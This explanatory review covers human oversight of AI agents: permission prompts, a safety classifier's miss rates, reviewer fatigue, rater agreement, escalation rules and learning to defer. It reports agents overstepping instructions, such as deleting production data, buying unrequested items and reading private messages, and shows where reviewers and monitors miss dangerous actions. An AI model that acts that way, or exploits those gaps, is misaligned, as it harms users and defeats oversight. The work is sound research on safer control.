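Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm as severe as deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of the harmful actions may also have been allowed by a broad rule rather than by someone clicking "yes".

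The study also compared the classifier with typical reviewers rather than careful ones. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company conceded that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make agents safe, but noted that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in the content an agent reads.

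Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether about one tester in seven reads every prompt or most testers read about one prompt in seven. If a few testers read everything, an employer could find them and assign them the reviewing. If most testers read only some of the prompts, the employer would do better to change the prompts.

The single command also makes the fall from 17% to 5% harder to interpret, because the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have reached 50 sooner, so the late group may contain more people who never read them. By the fiftieth prompt, testers had also spent longer on watch, seen many similar prompts and learned that hardly any were dangerous, so several of the causes in the previous section could have contributed to the fall.

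The testers may not have become worse at recognising danger. If they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2. But if their refusals of safe commands fell from 3% to 0.5% over the session, their sensitivity stayed the same and they only began to require stronger evidence before refusing. To tell which happened, researchers would need to plant several dangerous commands per person at random points and also record how often people refuse ordinary prompts.

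People have done much better in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and other errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a sensitivity of roughly 1.8.

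Yan's participants had good reason to keep reading the prompts. There were only 18, each described an action in plain language, and more than a third called for a refusal. Unrequested actions are also sometimes welcome. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Anthropic's 13.6% is best read as a figure for people clicking through commands during a programming session. It is weak evidence of how well they can judge an agent's actions when the prompts are few and clear.

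### Confidence in finished code

Some users let the agent finish and then check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one failed the automatic checks and had a comment pointing out the problem, and one had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

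Participants readily found the faults that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 where participants had fixed the silent defect and 4.1 where they had not, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking how sure they were.

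In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond running the compulsory automatic checks. In 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases the participant examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. In five cases, the participant had this evidence on the screen but did not understand what it meant.

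Generic checking fails because reviewers have to work out what might be wrong before they can choose a test, and a warning to be careful doesn't help them do that. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this mistake, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

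Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect. These ratings were informative only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's ratings across tasks, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably predict who was about to miss something.

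Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on how many defects programmers fixed. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

Performance improved during the session, whereas it fell in Anthropic's study. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice may account for part of the gain. Their confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right than in the first round.

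A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The size of the difference is very uncertain, because the second figure comes from only six people and the tasks varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%.

### Following an agent's steps

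An agent can also show the reviewer how it reached its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays a trace (a record of its steps) with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

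The second study tried three shorter displays of a finished task. A flowchart showed the main steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. The flowchart may also have done worse because it showed little except the agent's process. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can search the right website in a sensible order and still copy the wrong number.

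The third study tested a new interface that showed the specification, with links from each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
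| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from participants accepting two more right answers with the new interface, while they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. But participants who missed errors were more confident with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that its green check marks may have contributed. The researchers had made the annotations by hand to follow the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark. The estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but the result is a reason not to judge a review interface by how confident or how fast it makes people.

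### How people choose when to look

Most programmers who use agents do not try to read everything with equal care. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 to see how common the same habits were. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% reported reading the requests carefully, 34% skimming them, and 21% approving by default. Some look mainly at one part of a request, such as the file name.

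Respondents try to focus on the riskier requests. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. Almost all are more willing to let an agent read something than change it. Many say they would never give certain permissions, such as access to sensitive data (62%) or full control of the machine (56%). A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, described generating the code, testing that it ran and shipping it without reading it.

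This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, and it resembles the strategy of the trusting reviewer in the first section, who refuses only on strong evidence. But to slow down at deletions, a person must read enough of every prompt to notice which ones are deletions. Anthropic's study used the kind of commands that people say they check, and people still approved most of them. A dangerous action may also look safe, as when a harmless-looking script contains a deletion.

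Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits and did not watch them work. They recruited some of the volunteers through online forums about AI agents. Judging by the other studies, 48% is probably an overestimate of how many people read carefully, because people who feel thorough often miss things.

Many people prefer to postpone the decision about what an agent may do. Yan had another 35 participants set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but when the agent asked about an action that went beyond its task, these participants approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.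 The comparison is inexact because Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, and those who had chosen "never" did not see the corresponding prompts.

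## Why reviewers disagree with each other and with themselves

When developers have no planted commands or other known answers to check reviews against, they mostly have to rely on how well reviewers agree. Fatigue is only one of several reasons reviewers disagree.

### The parts of noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgement into parts. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one reviewer flags more replies than another whatever the subject. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. One reviewer may be strict about medical advice and relaxed about violent fiction, while a colleague is the reverse. Occasion noise is variation within one person. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently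 on different days.

Suppose two reviewers rate the harmfulness of two AI replies from 0 to 100. The first gives 65 to a reply about medicines and 55 to a violent story, and the second gives 35 and 45. Their averages are 60 and 40, each 10 points from the overall average of 50, so the level noise is 10. Each rating is also 5 points from its reviewer's average, so the pattern noise is 5. The total noise is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points.

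With one rating per reply, nobody can tell whether those 5 points reflect a lasting disagreement or the reviewers' moods that day. The reviewers would have to rate the same replies again to find out.

Fatigue normally appears as occasion noise, but it can take other forms. If one reviewer always works the night shift, tiredness will look like a permanent difference in how strict that reviewer is. If fatigue makes all the reviewers more lenient at the same time, they will still agree with each other, so measures of agreement cannot detect the shared bias.

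Noise appears even in simple tasks. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, studied tests of common sense, including one that asks whether statements like "He drinks milk" are plausible. They found level and pattern noise in both a small laboratory group and a group of online workers. Changing whose labels counted as correct shifted estimates of human performance by up to almost 10 percent and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent.

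### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement flatters reviewers when most cases get the same answer. Suppose two people review the same 1,000 agent actions, and each approves 97% of them:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 945 | 25 | 970 |
| First reviewer refuses | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

They agree on 95% of the actions. But two people who approved 97% of actions at random, without reading any, would agree on about 94.2% (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03). Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts this chance agreement:

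κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.95 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.14. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low figure reflects real disagreement about what to refuse, since both reviewers refused only 5 of the 55 actions that at least one of them refused.

However, κ also depends on the base rate. Suppose two reviewers each judge 90% of good cases and 90% of bad ones correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of cases regardless of how many are bad. But κ is 0.64 if half the cases are bad and 0.17 if only 3% are, even though the reviewers are equally accurate in both situations.

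Percentage agreement and κ can rank datasets in opposite orders. In *CourtGuard* (2026), people labelled the safety of AI responses to several sets of attack prompts. They were unanimous on 92% of responses in one set, with a κ of 0.527, but on only 80% in another, with a κ of 0.725. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports both measures, which is sensible for any queue in which bad cases are rare.

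### How often reviewers agree about AI outputs

Two people comparing AI responses typically prefer the same one about three times in four. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reviewers comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the company's researchers 73%. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the people who labelled the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. *TaP* (2025) found almost 80% agreement in a sample of 300 prompts. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 75% agreement corresponds to a κ of only about 0.5.

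Reviewers tend to agree more often about safety. In *RMB* (2024), they agreed on 70% of comparisons of helpfulness and 86% of comparisons of harmlessness. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two reviewers chose whether to allow, warn, send for review or refuse in 27,819 cases, and agreed on 85.5%. Only 518 of their 4,032 disagreements were between warning and review. In the rest, at least one reviewer chose to allow or refuse. *SalamahBench* (2026) found almost the same agreement, 85.8%, when two people sorted 1,440 responses into safe and unsafe (κ = 0.71). With three categories, agreement fell to 78.1%.

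Responses seem harder to judge than requests. In *BabelSafe* (2026), people in 13 language settings decided whether a text broke a specific safety rule. They matched the dataset's label for 88.1% of simple requests but only 72.6% of responses. A language model produced those labels, so the figures measure how often people agreed with the model, not with each other.

Some published figures look much better. Wang and colleagues report a κ of 0.89 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily. But they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar answers to each comparison and dropping comparisons on which even those three differed widely. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers kept the three closest of up to five ratings and had people check each rating at least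 twice.

The checks may have corrected real mistakes, but selecting answers that match raises agreement even when the answers are random. If five people each flip a coin, at least three will get the same result, so keeping three that match produces perfect agreement.

### The same person, asked twice

Few researchers check whether reviewers agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found such a check in only 56 of more than 80,000 publications on language processing. In their experiment, 16 people labelled 200 items, for example as offensive or not offensive, and labelled them again two weeks later. The same person's two labels for an item matched 74.2% of the time, while labels from two different people matched 66.7% of the time.

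Two reviewers disagreed in about 33% of cases, and the same reviewer later disagreed with their own answer in about 26%. Most of the disagreement between reviewers might therefore have appeared even if they had all held the same views. Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that earlier reviewers had disputed, so agreement on ordinary material should be higher.

Preferences between AI replies can be just as unstable. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of comparisons where they had first called one reply "much better", and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other reply. But these people were judging replies to their own questions, so they should have known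 what they wanted.

Reviewers are also inconsistent about matters of fact. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), reviewers marked errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips, then rechecked 90 of them. For the Italian descriptions, agreement between the two passes (κ) was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but 0.19 for missing names. The second time, reviewers marked only a third of the missing names they had marked before. Whether a description leaves out a name is hardly a matter of taste, so they probably overlooked many of these omissions on the second pass.

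*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives more extreme examples. One person scored the same AI reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with disabling a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of it. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeated ratings of identical replies but picked them because the scores differed, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

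On some tasks, reviewers are much more consistent with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of AI responses were, and most gave consistent ratings when they saw a pair again with the order reversed. But they agreed only modestly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to κ that works with any number of people, ranged from 0.33 for similarity of meaning to 0.61 for similarity of form. These reviewers seem to have had stable but different ideas of what "similar" means.

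None of these repeat studies isolates fatigue. The closest evidence comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labeled the sentiment of more than 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement fell from a κ of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also began to give the same label many times in a row, as people do when they stop paying attention.

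But the students' speed did not predict their agreement, though it might have if they had been rushing. They agreed more when they labelled a tweet at about the same time, with a κ of 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and the end of term, when the students spread their work over more days. Fatigue, scheduling and competing work could each explain the fall in agreement.

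Replacing people with AI judges does not remove occasion noise. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable model on one test of chat responses gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

### Mistakes and differences of values

Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that the word "unwanted" is essential to the definition of noise. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, but two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both be reporting their views accurately.

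Abercrombie and colleagues proposed asking people to label the same items again to help tell why they disagree. People who disagree with each other but repeat their own answers probably have different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or they are being careless. The idea is plausible, but it failed its first test. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and these categories did not predict how much people agreed with each other or with themselves. However, the test was weak because the two researchers often disagreed about which category an item belonged in.

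Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that reviewers can each be consistent while interpreting the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean comforting. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, and collecting more votes won't resolve it, but clearer written criteria might.

Whether averaging reviewers' answers removes meaningful disagreement depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for reviewers: extending the developers' own judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority to decide on behalf of the public. OpenAI used InstructGPT's reviewers in the first role, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Averaging makes sense in that role because a reviewer who departs from the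 developers' view is mistaken by their standard. It also makes sense when reviewers are estimating a fact.

When reviewers represent the public, combining their labels into a single answer can hide a minority's view. Suppose 60% of reviewers find a kind of joke harmless and 40%, mostly from the group it mocks, find it offensive. A majority vote will label every such joke harmless, and a model trained on those labels will learn nothing about the other view. Recording the 60–40 split would keep the minority's view in the training data.

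### What wrong labels cost in training

Random mistakes do not prevent a model from learning, but they increase the number of labels it needs. Suppose careful reviewers would prefer model A's answers to model B's in 60% of comparisons. If reviewers record the wrong answer a quarter of the time, they will choose A in only 55% (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). A's advantage over an even split falls from 10 points to 5, but the random variation in the results hardly changes. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of labels, detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many labels.

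More generally, if reviewers flip a share e of two-way labels at random, the number of labels needed grows by about

1 ÷ (1 − 2e)²

Reviewers with an error rate of e need about 1.6 times as many labels as perfect reviewers at e = 0.1, 4 times as many at e = 0.25 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. If two reviewers make independent mistakes at the same rate, we can estimate e from how often they agree. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate implies an e of about 0.16, which means a little over twice as many labels as perfect reviewers would need. This estimate is rough because it treats every disagreement as a mistake and every comparison as equally hard.

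A developer with a fixed budget can collect one label for each of many comparisons or several labels for each of fewer comparisons. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time and the budget covers 3,000 labels. By the formula, 3,000 comparisons labeled once each are worth about 1,080 perfect labels. If three people instead label each of 1,000 comparisons and the majority decides, the resulting 1,000 labels are more accurate but worth only about 630 perfect ones.

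This helps explain why OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison for its summarisation model. It also found that discarding low-confidence labels, or labels from reviewers who agreed less with others, did not improve the reward model. Approving an agent's actions is different because later correct decisions do not undo a wrong one.

The formula fails when mistakes lean in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could cause this if it led many reviewers to favour the same kind of reply. More labels would then teach the model the distorted preference more precisely. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data showing that it happens.

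In existing ratings of how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent reviewers gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Excluding these reviewers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a link between inconsistency and leniency. The scale could also explain part of the link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether excluding the less consistent reviewers would produce a better model.

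### When a majority vote helps

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

Majority voting works only if each reviewer is right more than half the time. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If three of them voted independently, the majority would refuse only about 5%. If a single refusal were enough to stop a command, the three would stop about 35% of dangerous commands. They would also stop about 9% of safe commands if each tester refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do.

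In OpenAI's summarisation work, taking the majority of three reviewers' labels raised agreement with the company's researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers often disagreed with each other too, which limited how far agreement could rise. If everyone had made independent mistakes at rates that fit the published agreement figures, the majority would have matched a researcher about 78% of the time. These reviewers' mistakes may therefore have been close to independent.

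When reviewers tire together, their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose each of three reviewers is right 90% of the time when fresh and 70% when tired, and spends half the time in each state. If they tire at unrelated times, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all tire together, it is right 97% of the time when they are fresh and 78% when they are tired, or 88% overall. The average barely falls, but the mistakes are concentrated in the tired hours. The damage is far worse if tired reviewers stop reading and approve everything, because three of them then catch no more mistakes than one would.

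Relying on the same system has a similar effect, which can last all day. If three reviewers accept every suggestion from a system that is right 80% of the time, they will always agree, but their majority vote will still be right only 80% of the time.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how GPT-4's suggestions influenced 410 people who identified themes in quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they could not see its suggestions, and 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Experts were also influenced. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), the similarity between experts' labels and a model's rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when the experts could see its suggestions.

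People and models may also make the same mistakes independently. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) found signs that language models and online workers tended to mislabel the same items when labeling the purpose of remarks in a dialogue. In four of its six tasks, however, the best model had almost no such overlap with the reference labels.

When reviewers have seen a model's suggestions, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, against majority labels from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

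## How many cases to send to a reviewer who tires

It makes sense to send an action to a reviewer when the expected harm that the review prevents exceeds the cost of the review. Let p be the probability that the action is dangerous, r the probability that the reviewer refuses it if it is, H the harm it would do, and c the cost of the review, including the reviewer's time and the occasional refusal of a safe action. The system should escalate when

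p × r × H > c

Suppose a dangerous command would take 500 minutes to fix and each review takes one minute. A reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous commands should see any command with more than a 0.25% chance of being dangerous, since 1 ÷ (0.8 × 500) is 0.0025. For a reviewer who catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the threshold rises to about 1.5%, so fewer cases are worth sending.

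r depends on which cases the system escalates and how many. *READY or Not* (2026) analyses a rule that accepts an agent's finished result when a confidence signal reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. Moving the threshold can change the reviewer's success rate, because a more selective rule may leave the reviewer with harder cases. A longer queue can also lower r by tiring the reviewer, so a developer who measures r with a short, mixed queue may overestimate it.

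### When more reviews mean more misses

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a tiring reviewer with a simple formula. The probability of catching a dangerous action at the ℓ-th review is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th review and stays there.

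Suppose an agent attempts 200 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter escalates the 30 that look riskiest, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The other 2 go through unreviewed. The reviewer tires only slightly over the last five reviews and misses about 0.1 of the 8 on average, so about 2.1 dangerous actions get through in total. If the system escalates all 200, the reviewer checks most of them at 20% reliability and misses about 6.2 of the dangerous ones, assuming these are spread evenly through the queue.

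The table adds three variations. In the second row, the filter has to escalate 60 actions to include a ninth dangerous one.

| Policy | Dangerous actions never reviewed | Missed by reviewers | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate the 30 riskiest | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Escalate the 60 riskiest | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Escalate all 200 as they arrive | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Escalate all 200, riskiest 30 first | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
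| Escalate all 200, shared by four reviewers | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Full escalation does badly here only because one person reviews everything in the order it arrives. If that person could start with the riskiest cases, reviewing everything would beat reviewing 30, because even a tired reviewer catches something. A company can sort finished outputs this way, but usually not approval prompts, because the agent waits for each answer before it continues. With four reviewers, full escalation also beats sending 30 cases to one person, although it takes far more reviewer time.

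The rule must also count the later misses that a review causes by tiring the reviewer. Once the reviewer has passed their capacity, each further review lowers the reliability of later ones by 0.02, until reliability reaches its floor. If four dangerous actions are still to come before then, one more review adds 0.08 expected misses. If all dangerous actions would do equal harm, a reviewer whose reliability has dropped to 0.9 should therefore skip any action with less than a 9% chance of being dangerous, even if reviewing it would take no time.

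The formula overestimates reviewers because it assumes they are perfect when fresh. If they instead catch 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% afterwards, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, the number of cases they receive hardly matters. About 8.6 dangerous actions get through when the system escalates 30 cases, and 9.2 when it escalates all 200.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server, and deliberately included many hard cases. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk and a language model scored the rest. Turan then varied the score at which the system escalated an action.

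| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data about people, and acknowledges that the safest rate falls below 100% because of that assumption. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, because 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. With so many dangerous actions, even the safest policies send 80 or 90 actions to a reviewer who starts to tire after at most 50.

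Turan labelled the actions alone, then had a language model label them as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of κ for more than two reviewers) of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. These figures describe how a model responds to different instructions, and human reviewers might agree more or less.

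### Waiting times and changing conditions

Overload causes delays as well as mistakes. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalations as a queue with random arrivals and reviews of varying length. Suppose one reviewer takes two minutes per case on average, and so can handle 30 an hour. Under *SARC*'s assumptions, if 15 cases arrive per hour, the average wait before a review starts is two minutes. At 24 an hour the wait is 8 minutes, and at 29 it is almost an hour. At 30 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

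A company therefore has to choose its escalation rule and its staffing together. *SARC* also requires the system to refuse an action by default if no reviewer can get to it in time, but it does not address how a growing backlog affects reviewers' accuracy. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which also models congestion among reviewers, assumes they are always right and leaves fatigue to future research.

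In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose moving the threshold as the reviewer's circumstances change. Their example is a submarine crew member who watches for cyberattacks while doing other work. The system would estimate how busy the crew member is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. It would let only more important alerts through at busy times, and the threshold would drop again when the vessel's communications are open to outside attack. The system would save every alert it handled itself for later audit, and would sometimes make the crew member review a case anyway to keep them in practice. Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that the vessel's data predict how well people review, but have not tested this.

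### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, developers train a rule that decides whether the machine or a person handles each case, instead of setting a threshold by hand. Older methods hand over a case whenever the machine's confidence is low. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right.

Choosing cases by the model's confidence alone can give the opposite answer from comparing that confidence with reviewers' accuracy. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in its reading of a blurred scan, and radiologists are right about such scans 55% of the time. On a clearer scan, the model has 90% confidence, but radiologists are right 97% of the time. A rule based on confidence alone would send radiologists the blurred scan and leave the clearer one to the model. If the model's confidence is accurate, sending them the clearer scan instead should lead to fewer errors.

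In the basic version, training tries to minimise the average of

(1 − d) × [machine is wrong] + d × [person is wrong]

where d is 1 if the system hands over the case and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Because a count of mistakes jumps between whole numbers, developers train on a smoother function that leads to the same best rule. They also need examples of the person's answers, including wrong ones.

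This basic version ignores workload. If one reviewer is better than the machine and every other reviewer on all cases, it will send that person every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases each reviewer can get in a batch, such as a day's work. A model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to get as many correct decisions as possible within the limits.

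Assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time on case 1 and 90% on case 2, while Ben is right 90% of the time on case 1 and 60% on case 2, and each can take one case. Giving case 1 to Ana because she is better at it leaves case 2 to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana raises the expected number to 1.8.

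Alves and colleagues tested the method on applications to open bank accounts, of which about 1.1% were fraudulent. In their main setting, missing a fraud counted as about 17 times as bad as rejecting an honest applicant, and the training gave worse mistakes more weight. The method needed only one reviewer's past answer per case, which is what most companies have. It reduced the weighted total of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. A workload limit of this kind prevents overload, but it doesn't model how overload affects people, and the nine fraud analysts in the test were simulated to be as reliable on the last case of the day as on the first.

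### Adding fatigue to the rule

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models fatigue with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy depends on how many cases they have handled in the session. Accuracy first rises as the reviewer warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one test, with 200 images to sort into 100 categories, the simulated reviewers started at 70–90% accuracy and peaked at 80–100% after 5 to 20 images. Their accuracy eventually fell towards 40–50%, dropping fastest after 50 to 100 images.

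The system then decides who handles each image, based on the image and the reviewer's workload so far. Each image handed over adds one to the workload, and the reviewer doesn't recover until the next session, so each decision affects later ones. If the machine has an 85% chance of being right about an image and a fresh reviewer has a 95% chance, handing it over makes a correct answer more likely. But it also brings the reviewer closer to the point where their accuracy declines, and it may be better to save them for images on which the machine is right only 40% of the time.

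Zhang and colleagues train the system by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out decisions and receives a reward for each correct answer. They also set a range for the share of images that go to the reviewer, for example 55% to 65%. If the share leaves this range during training, the system receives a penalty that grows until the share is back within it. The upper limit keeps the reviewer's workload down, and the lower limit stops the system from leaving the reviewer out.

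On four sets of images, the method beat the best of four others by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points in accuracy, averaged over every possible split of the work between machine and reviewer. On the 100-category task, when every method had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, the method's lead was 0.8 points with reviewers who hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

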